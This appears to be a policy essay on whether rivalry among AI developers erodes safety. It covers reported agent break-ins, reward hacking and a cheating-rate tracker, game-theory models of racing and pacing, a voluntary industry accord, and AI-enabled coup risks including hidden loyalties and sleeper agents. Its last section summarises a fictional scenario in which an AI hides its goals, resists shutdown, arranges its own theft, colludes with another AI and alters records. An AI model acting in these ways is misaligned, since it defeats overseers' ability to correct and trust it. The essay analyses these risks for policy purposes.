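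OpenAI hurried the release of GPT-4o in 2024, allowing about a week for safety testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date that leadership had set. OpenAI announced the model a day before Google's annual developer conference. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on major benchmarks in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to drop everything and improve ChatGPT, Built In reports.

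The emails show that executives put the schedule first, but not why the schedule was so tight or whether they would have accepted a delay if Anthropic and Google had not existed. A company with no competitors can still rush to meet a date that it has promised to investors or that a manager's bonus depends on.

Some of the facts fit other explanations better. OpenAI says in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Pressure to launch a product can't directly explain how OpenAI handled that model, although a company in a race also wants strong internal models to help build the next ones.

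OpenAI also found that its training had accidentally reinforced some of the bad behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly exploited their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. Axios reports that one agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit. This is a familiar problem in machine learning, and it would exist even if there were only one developer.

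Meta and Anthropic also had models break into real companies during testing. Both traced their incidents to a mistake by the same contractor, Irregular, which had left the models connected to the internet. The target in Meta's test was a fictitious company that happened to have the same name as a real one.

None of these explanations rules out rivalry as a contributing factor. A company with more time can check its contractor's settings, find out which test tasks are impossible and pause a test while someone investigates an alarm. Competition could therefore have made each of these mistakes more likely without directly causing any of them. But by the same reasoning, almost any mistake by a busy company could count as evidence of a race, which makes the theory hard to test.

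OpenAI's systems broke into or tried to break into other organisations in about a dozen known incidents, some of which experts considered the most disturbing in the industry. 凤凰网 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the incidents were partly due to OpenAI's own poor security and sloppy training, but that its rivals were not much better. Competition alone can't explain why OpenAI did worse than its rivals, since they faced it too.

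There is strong evidence that OpenAI knowingly chose speed over better monitoring at least once. Competition was probably one reason, since OpenAI was under heavy pressure from Anthropic and Google, but nobody outside the company can say how much it mattered.

### Developers that held back

OpenAI also made decisions that put safety ahead of releasing models quickly. In August it slowed the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October launch. The model was more capable than its predecessor, but in tests it was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to act without permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

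Competition didn't force OpenAI to go ahead with that release. But the company was unusually free to cancel it, because its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, kept the record on Epoch AI's index until November. Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face attack, and other states had told it to preserve documents. A developer that was behind and not under legal scrutiny might have released the model.

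Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

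"Many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. If the report is right, the companies are holding back their best models despite the incentive to sell them, as a believer in market discipline would hope. But they trained those models before they knew how to control them, and employees may still be using them for research. Competition may affect how fast companies train models more than when they release them, and customers see only the releases.

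The results of a public tracker that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December are harder to explain by competition alone. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
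| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models compete in roughly the same market, yet these rates are far apart, and two models from Google differ almost eightfold. Competition evidently does not determine how careful a developer is, and it leaves companies a lot of freedom to make a model that behaves well or badly.

This doesn't show that competition has no effect. If rivalry had raised every model's cheating rate by a quarter, the rates would still differ about as widely. Cheating is also a poor measure of overall safety effort, because it annoys customers, which gives developers a commercial reason to prevent it.

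The two best-behaved models also came from the two companies that led Epoch AI's index. Perhaps companies in the lead can take more care. It is equally possible that the skills needed to train a capable model also help to train an honest one, or that buyers of expensive models insist on honesty. Five models are too few to tell which of these explanations, if any, is right.

### What happened in other industries

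Industries with thousands of competitors and years of records give clearer answers, although they don't all agree.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Drivers want their cars to pass, but passing a car that pollutes too much is illegal and harms people who breathe the exhaust.

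The opposite happened in English hospitals. In 2006 the government let patients choose between hospitals, while fixing the price hospitals received for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had few, before and after the change. Patients became less likely to die in areas with more competition between hospitals, and their treatment cost no more. One of the main measures was deaths after heart attacks. People having a heart attack don't choose their hospital, so the researchers treated those deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, though some critics doubt that they are.

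Under an earlier reform, in the 1990s, the same hospitals competed for contracts from public bodies and family doctors, who could compare prices and waiting times but had no published death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, but that more of their heart attack patients died.

| Market | Whom carelessness harmed | What buyers could easily judge | Effect of more competition |
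|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The public | Whether the car passed | Less care |
| English hospitals, 1990s | The patient | Prices and waiting times | Less care, shorter waits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | The patient | Quality, at least roughly, with prices fixed | More care |

Competition improved what buyers wanted and could judge, but worsened other things that were costly to provide. In AI, an agent that deletes its owner's files is like poor hospital care, because it harms the customer, who can notice the problem. A model that helps a stranger design a pathogen is more like a polluting car with a valid emissions certificate, since the harm falls mainly on other people.

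OpenAI's employees had asked it to monitor agents during internal tests. Buyers could see when the next model came out but not how well OpenAI did this monitoring, just as death rates were hidden in the 1990s because nobody published them.

The emissions study also supports the worry about letting AI developers choose their own evaluators. The stations were private companies that were supposed to enforce a public standard on their own customers.

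These comparisons are good evidence of the effect's direction, but not of its size. A frontier developer might destroy its whole industry, which gives it a reason to be careful that a testing station or hospital, as one of thousands, doesn't have.

### How to find out

To measure the effect of competition, a researcher needs a change in competitive pressure that is unrelated to how careful a company already was. Comparing careful and careless companies is not enough, because they also differ in their managers, products and money.

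A rival's unexpected release might help show whether competition makes developers less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers normally test a model for 40 days before launch, but for only 30 after a rival surprises them. If testing of models for internal use falls from 40 days to 37 over the same period, then about seven of the ten lost days are probably due to the rival, and the other three to something that affected all testing. The comparison would understate the effect of competition if the race also led developers to rush testing of their internal models.

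In June 2026, a US government order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. This was close to a natural experiment, because for a few weeks the other developers had one less strong competitor for reasons unrelated to their own safety practices. If competition makes developers hurry, the others should have tested for longer during those weeks. However, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in the same period at the administration's request, so any longer testing there could have resulted from that request.

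Even a well-designed study would have few cases to work with. If five developers each released four major models a year, there would be only 20 cases a year, and testing methods change quickly. Combining several years of records would help, if the companies had kept comparable ones.

Outsiders don't have the basic data to judge whether competition has made developers less careful. Companies rarely publish when testing of a model began and ended, how much computing power and staff time it used, or whether anyone moved the launch date. They also don't publish how many agents they run, which makes counts of incidents misleading. A company with 12 escapes in 10 million runs has four times as many incidents as one with three in a million, but a lower rate. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

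According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let outsiders investigate the causes of the most serious ones. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but not the company's decisions before and after the attack. A study of competition would need a record of those decisions, including the warnings that executives accepted. The public knows that OpenAI's executives overruled two employees, but not how many others persuaded the executives to wait.

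## Whether rival companies can hold back without being forced

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI cancelled a finished model that it could legally have sold. One company can hold back for a while, but it is harder for rivals to hold back together and keep doing so. Whether they can depends largely on how they respond to one another, which most models of the AI race leave out.

### Two firms that can react to each other

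In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this kind of reaction between two firms. At any moment, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1.

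If neither firm is above the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. That risk stays the same or grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at a rate of e^(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. When both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. They can also pace, meaning they raise their capabilities exactly in step with the threshold. Pacing carries no risk, but profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the rate at which the threshold rises.

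Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ* and the firms discount future profit at rate *r*. Starting level at the threshold, each firm is worth this many times its current yearly profit:

- If both race: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)
- If both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

The two are equal when *λ* = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), meaning that the yearly risk from racing equals the growth that pacing gives up. With the invented values *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, this happens when *λ* is 0.05 a year.

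When the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to a firm. It depends on how patient the firm is. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by two percentage points with each year of racing, the effective hazard is about 0.096 for a firm that discounts at 15% a year. For a firm that discounts at 50%, it is 0.042, because most of the danger comes too late to matter much to the firm.

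There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

In the lowest region, a promise to slow down is useless because both firms would rather race than pace together. The hazard there can be just under 0.05 a year, which adds up to a nearly 40% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

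### Why both can keep racing when both would rather slow down

Now take a constant hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 15%. If each firm had to choose one speed forever, the firms would be worth these multiples of their current yearly profit (A's first):

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 10, 10 | 3.3, 20 |
| A races | 20, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would race. But if B can see A speed up and immediately starts racing too, A ends up with about 6.7 instead of 20, so A does better to keep pacing. Each firm can pace until the other races, then race forever. In the middle region, this threat is enough to keep both firms pacing without a regulator or a contract.

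But the two firms can also get stuck in a race. Suppose one is sure that the other will race whatever happens. If they are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still advances the frontier at full speed. A firm in the lead can reduce the danger for a time by slowing down, but it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.15 a year. If its rival slowed too, it would get back (1 − *g*)*β*, or 0.10, because the rival would take less of its business. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile once the hazard reaches 0.05, while slowing down alone requires a hazard of 0.15.

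Between those figures, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A public promise can change those expectations even without penalties.

Faster safety research also helps, because it brings the safe speed closer to full speed, so a leader gives up less by slowing down. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.1 would then be enough to make a leader slow down alone.

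Restraint gets harder the longer the firms put it off. Models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms still face the hazard while safety catches up. In the example, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up in less than about three years and three months. If they have advanced too far for that, they would rather keep racing.

The leader also has to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it catches up, while the firm in front waits or moves with the threshold. Sometimes the leader does best by racing a little further before it waits. A company that has just spent billions of dollars getting ahead may not want to let its rival catch up, even if it takes the danger seriously.

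### Models that rivals can't see

A firm's threat to race can deter a rival from speeding up only if the firm would notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so outsiders may not learn about a burst of progress until months later.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and a rival first sees the model when it is deployed. A firm that cheats can therefore race unnoticed for the whole lag. By the time its rival reacts, the cheating firm has a lead it can keep, and it earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

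With the same invented numbers, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard a year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 12 months |
| 0.10 | 5 years and 9 months |

If a company can cheat undetected for a few months, cooperation breaks down only when the danger is barely large enough to justify cooperating. When the danger is greater, a company has more reason to fear the race its cheating would start. Evaluators inside the companies could expose cheating sooner if they told rivals what they saw.

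But this version of the model assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so hidden progress can be dangerous even before deployment.

A bigger problem is that both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is, while nobody knows this about real AI. If one company thinks current methods can handle an AI system and another thinks they can't, the second will think the first is cheating when it moves at a pace it honestly believes is safe. Both could then start racing even though neither had cheated.

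### Three developers that can't react

Gan's three developers have less chance to cooperate, because each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. If they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%.

Danger comes from two sources in the model. Keeping an AI system of a given capability in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk at each step up in capability. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%. If safety research had no effect, delay would only add risk, and even a common rule wouldn't slow developers down.

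The common rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Research can still continue because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Over 69 months it grows nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of a developer's computing power at the end is more than its entire stock at the start. Modest cuts have little effect for the same reason. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period by only about four months.

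In Gan's model, developers race because each ignores the danger it poses to rivals (the hazard externality) and because they are competing for a large commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating any one rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

In the model, adding developers makes each one less willing to delay and more inclined to put its computing power into capability research. With two developers, one more month of delay has to cut the total hazard by 5 percentage points before a developer will accept it. That threshold rises to 8.3 points with three developers and 10.6 with four. The share of computing power they give to capability research rises from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four, which is the model's upper limit.

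This calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure is greatest with three developers, and in a larger field each may go more slowly. But in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five developers, each additional developer still raises the total risk.

If developers immediately published all their capability findings, none could get ahead, and the hazard externality would also disappear. Each developer's research would advance everyone's models, so that developer would bear all the danger its work added. Developers would then use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, compared with 0.33% if the contest ended but they kept their findings secret. Reporting only how much computing power goes to safety wouldn't have the same effect as publishing capability findings, because it wouldn't help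 rivals catch up.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper need much less openness. They only have to see how capable their rival is, because they can respond to it. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they can respond, but training a new model takes months.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers slows down and the other two adjust:

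| Its research share | Its rivals' share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one developer almost stops, it achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from removing the developer's own danger. Even if its rivals had not changed their speed, the risk would have fallen to about 61%.

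If one developer slows down, its rivals might even speed up. When all developers are going at about the same speed, the others respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of a company's value, where *N* is the number of developers. That is three times with three developers and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

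A shared promise would also fail in this model, because any developer that agreed to go slowly would gain by going faster. But the model gives the other developers no way to punish one that breaks the promise, so this result is weaker evidence against agreements between companies that can watch one another.

### The assumptions behind the percentages

Gan takes both the starting figures and the 40% risk under a cap from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and uses that risk to set how much safety research helps. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that developers discount future money at 3% a year and that the prize makes up half the industry's value. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would use half their computing power for capability research, so the model can't be evidence that they do.

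No strength of contest produces this behaviour if the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same 75% risk into less time makes each month at a given level more dangerous, so hurrying through avoids more of the risk. No strength of contest produces it either if most of the danger comes from using models rather than training new ones, or if a 12-month pause for safety research would still leave a risk above 49%.

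It also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Developers would then use more than half their computing power for capability research even if speed won them no prize, because the danger would be too small to deter them. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though those aren't estimates for an all-out race. The percentages above are unreliable for anyone who shares those estimates.

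Where the fit fails, the developers usually race harder. If the contest keeps its original strength and the dangerous period lasts nine months, they use the maximum 95% and face a 77% risk. A common rule also helps when the danger is lower, cutting a 25% risk to 3.8%. The case for a common rule is therefore more robust than any particular estimate of the damage from racing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

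On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All five American frontier developers took part. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

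The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
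4. An independent committee of the board, which oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, though such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. They accepted that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start" and Sacks saying the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also described it as a start, and as something the whole industry could agree to. The terms are mild partly because the signatories disagree about how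 dangerous AI is, and an agreement that all of them will sign can't require much more than the least worried company will accept.

More than two months passed before the companies had any deadlines. On 3 December they agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

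| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to hold a meeting of independent board members on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

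The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only an aim. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing a team, signing a contract and publishing a timetable. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would keep their word. The accord had not visibly slowed the race by then, and Anthropic had released its record-setting Fable 5.2 in November.

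The companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who may audit. But the question is a good one, given how private emissions testers behaved when they had to compete for customers.

### What the accord could change

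In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. It can still reduce the danger if it leads companies to do more safety work. If audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The developers would offset part of this improvement by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

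If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, the developers would respond by racing faster. In the cases Gan tried, this offset between 26% and 34% of the gain. The accord doesn't require any particular share or result, so even these improvements depend on the companies choosing to do more.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests using the auditors differently, to report how capable each company's internal models are. Rivals would then learn sooner when someone sped up, and a promise to hold back would be easier to keep. But the accord doesn't require companies to make audit results public, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Sharing a few agreed measures of capability with the other signatories would take only a small change to the accord's text, but companies would probably resist it because rivals would also learn how far behind they were.

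### Pledges that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including all five of today's American frontier developers, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves. The pledge applied regardless of what rivals did, and competition has made such promises hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic limited its own commitment to pause to cases where it has a significant lead.

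A promise to slow down if rivals do should be easier to keep, because a company that honours it doesn't fall behind. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported pacing in September, but their support didn't commit them to slowing down if a rival did.

OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shared its values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise depends on a rival being ahead rather than slowing down, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

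Other conditions have let companies take fewer safety precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy change worked similarly. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, companies have stated fairly clearly that they may speed up if a rival does, but have said much less about when they would slow down together.

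Conditional pledges can also fail to take effect. If every company promises to slow down once the others have, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. They could fix this by agreeing on a starting date, or one company could slow down first for a short time.

Slowing down first may cost a firm little. In the example with a hazard of 0.1, a firm that drops to the safe speed for three months while its rival races loses about 4% of its later profits. If the rival then joins it, the firm is worth roughly 40% more than it would have been in a race, so a one-in-ten chance that the rival will follow makes the attempt worthwhile. The loss is greater where a single prize matters more. In Gan's contest, if one of three equal developers arrives three months late, its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 29%.

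A company might pledge to slow down only if all four of its American rivals do. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of joining, the condition has only about a 66% chance of being met. The company could instead pledge to slow down if most developers near the frontier do, and specify which measure of progress counts, who checks it and how quickly the company will respond. Without those details, it can always say that its rivals haven't slowed down enough.

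### What the companies' behaviour can tell a government

So far self-regulation has produced safety policies, promises of audits and a few cancelled or delayed models, but no case of rival frontier developers slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers two explanations for the lack of a joint slowdown, and these call for different policies.

Executives may think the danger is too small to justify slowing down, even if everyone else slowed too. In the example, this would be true even of an executive who puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade at 10%. That implies a hazard of only about 0.01 a year, well below the 0.05 at which joint pacing becomes worthwhile. If this is why companies don't slow down, better monitoring and sincere promises won't help. A government that thinks the risk is too high for the public would have to impose a limit.

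Alternatively, executives may think the danger is large enough to justify holding back but expect their rivals to keep racing. Many of them say this. If they mean it, they may need little more than a reliable way to check on one another and permission to act on what they learn.

A government can find out whether AI companies would slow down if their rivals did, without first deciding how fast AI should advance. It could give the companies a trusted way to compare their progress, tell them that a joint slowdown would be legal, and name a date when it could begin. If they still didn't slow down, their rivals' pace would no longer be a good excuse.

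## Whether one project would be more dangerous than several

Merging the frontier developers would end the race between them, but it would also remove the organisations best able to notice and resist abuses by whoever ran the merged project. This is the main objection to consolidation, and it would hold even if the project never had an accident, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could give that owner more power than any ruler has had.

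### How a few people could take over a country

Every ruler so far has needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can leak or delay a plan, and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that if AI could replace these people, rulers would no longer need their consent. The paper is about systems that outperform top experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, far beyond anything that existed at the time.

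AI staff could be openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody has planned a coup, but when the head of state gives an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused, some of the robots carry it out.

The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose engineers were mostly AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. Models with this loyalty might eventually reach the armed forces through a contractor. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, and Forethought expects more advanced ones to be very hard to detect.

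One person could also seize power by having much better AI than everyone else. A president or executive with millions of copies of an AI that hacks at an expert level might break into military systems. The same AI could help a president win elections and find legal ways to weaken the courts. Someone attempting a coup wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out.

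Seizing power in any of these ways becomes easier as AI takes over research at the developers. Many employees can now use their company's best models. If AI did their jobs, a handful of executives might be the only people who knew what the newest model could do, and there would be no staff to refuse an order or talk to a reporter. Employees wrote the warnings about monitoring that OpenAI's executives overruled, which is why the public knows they were overruled.

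Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup of this kind, so the argument relies on reasoning about incentives. Its weakest assumption is probably that armed forces would deploy such systems without adequate safeguards. Forethought replies that fear of losing a war could lead a normally cautious army to rush deployment.

### What merging the developers would change

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power.

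Rival developers have a commercial reason to expose a hidden loyalty in a competitor's AI, and they employ people who understand the technology well enough to spot one. If a single project were far ahead, outside auditors would have to examine its AI with weaker AI. The project could use its own best models for the audit, but those might have the same hidden loyalty. The government would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect every AI system it used.

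Companies that compete for customers have to sell them good AI fairly soon after building it. A single project could keep its best models to itself while everyone else fell further behind. It would probably also have closer ties to the White House, because a president could spend more time on one project than on each of five.

The effect on security is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, which should make its models harder to steal. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have as many staff and buildings for spies to exploit as the separate companies had. Forethought thinks the government could probably secure several companies well enough, but says its authors are not security experts.

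Good design could reduce the concentration of power in a single central project. The project might only train and test models, while private companies adapted them and sold access. Forethought also wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee the project, and no single official to have too much authority within it. But a government could later abandon these rules. Competing companies would sell access to their models even without a rule, because they need the revenue to survive.

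Every additional company adds a leader who might try to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer's leader has a 5% chance of trying, and that the leader of a single project would succeed 60% of the time. A single project would then carry a 3% risk. With five developers, the total risk is lower only if each attempt has less than about a 12% chance of success, so the other four would have to stop most attempts that would otherwise succeed. They might well manage this if all five were evenly matched, but probably not if one had pulled far ahead.

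### How far five companies spread power

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the filing shows how few people will control the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the stock comes in five classes, of which the public can buy only Class A. Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1%. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will generally not change the result.

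Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote but own a much smaller share of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a charitable fund are about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same share of the vote.

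The founders don't have complete control, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share that elects a majority of the board. The trust has one empty seat and four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Wise (2026) says in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the seven founders, which is true of most shareholder votes but not of the election of most directors.

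If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Control could become even more concentrated as founders leave, because two people could direct the share if only three remained and a simple majority decided.

A federal agency that developed AI would have different checks:

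| | Anthropic under its filing | A federal AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its leaders | The trust elects most directors, and the founders' share decides the rest | The president normally nominates them and the Senate confirms them |
| Who can cut off its money | Customers, investors and lenders | Congress |
| Who can demand its records | The board, and courts and regulators within their legal powers | Congress, courts and an inspector general |
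| What the public can do | Buy shares that can't outvote the founders, or stop using Claude | Vote for a new president and Congress |
| Whether it could use force | It has no legal power to | It belongs to a government with an army and police |

Both arrangements depend on leaders telling their overseers the truth, although more outsiders have the formal power to restrain the agency. A board can do little to stop executives from misusing a new model if it learns about the model only from them, and a congressional committee that relies solely on officials for its information has the same problem.

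The last row is the main reason to fear a public monopoly more than a private company. A chief executive who wanted to take over the country would first have to defeat the government, while a president who controlled the only frontier AI would already be commander-in-chief. A single national project would also come close to the alliance of corporate and state power that Sacks fears.

The five companies are less independent than they look, though. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. The shares carry no ordinary voting rights, but they let Google profit from the success of one of its main rivals. All five are also American, and in June 2026 the government persuaded or ordered two of them to restrict their best models within a few days. Having separate companies therefore does more to spread power among executives than to protect the public from a president who can put pressure on all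 of them.

### When the companies' AI systems compete for control

Having several developers could also lead to a bad outcome without any human attempting a coup, because their AI systems might seek power for themselves. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 about a month ahead of two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and more than six months ahead of a Chinese company, DeepCent.

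The scenario is a variation on the group's earlier *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain had no close American rival. When the company finds that its best AI is misaligned, the AI resists being shut down, whereas in the earlier story's more hopeful ending it let people do so. The new version also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government responds somewhat more competently and that AI is better at persuading people. The author kept the original dates to make the two stories comparable, but thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035.

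Competition for customers leads to an early disaster. NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. After a public outcry, the company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, takes longer to adopt a way of reasoning that people can't read, and its AI, Elara-3, turns out to be trustworthy. OpenBrain devotes only 3% of its computing power to safety. Its AI, Agent-4, develops goals of its own and hides them.

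Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together. Meanwhile, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 is more capable and has altered its own records, so the human experts are unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, then has most of OpenBrain's chips sold to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph.

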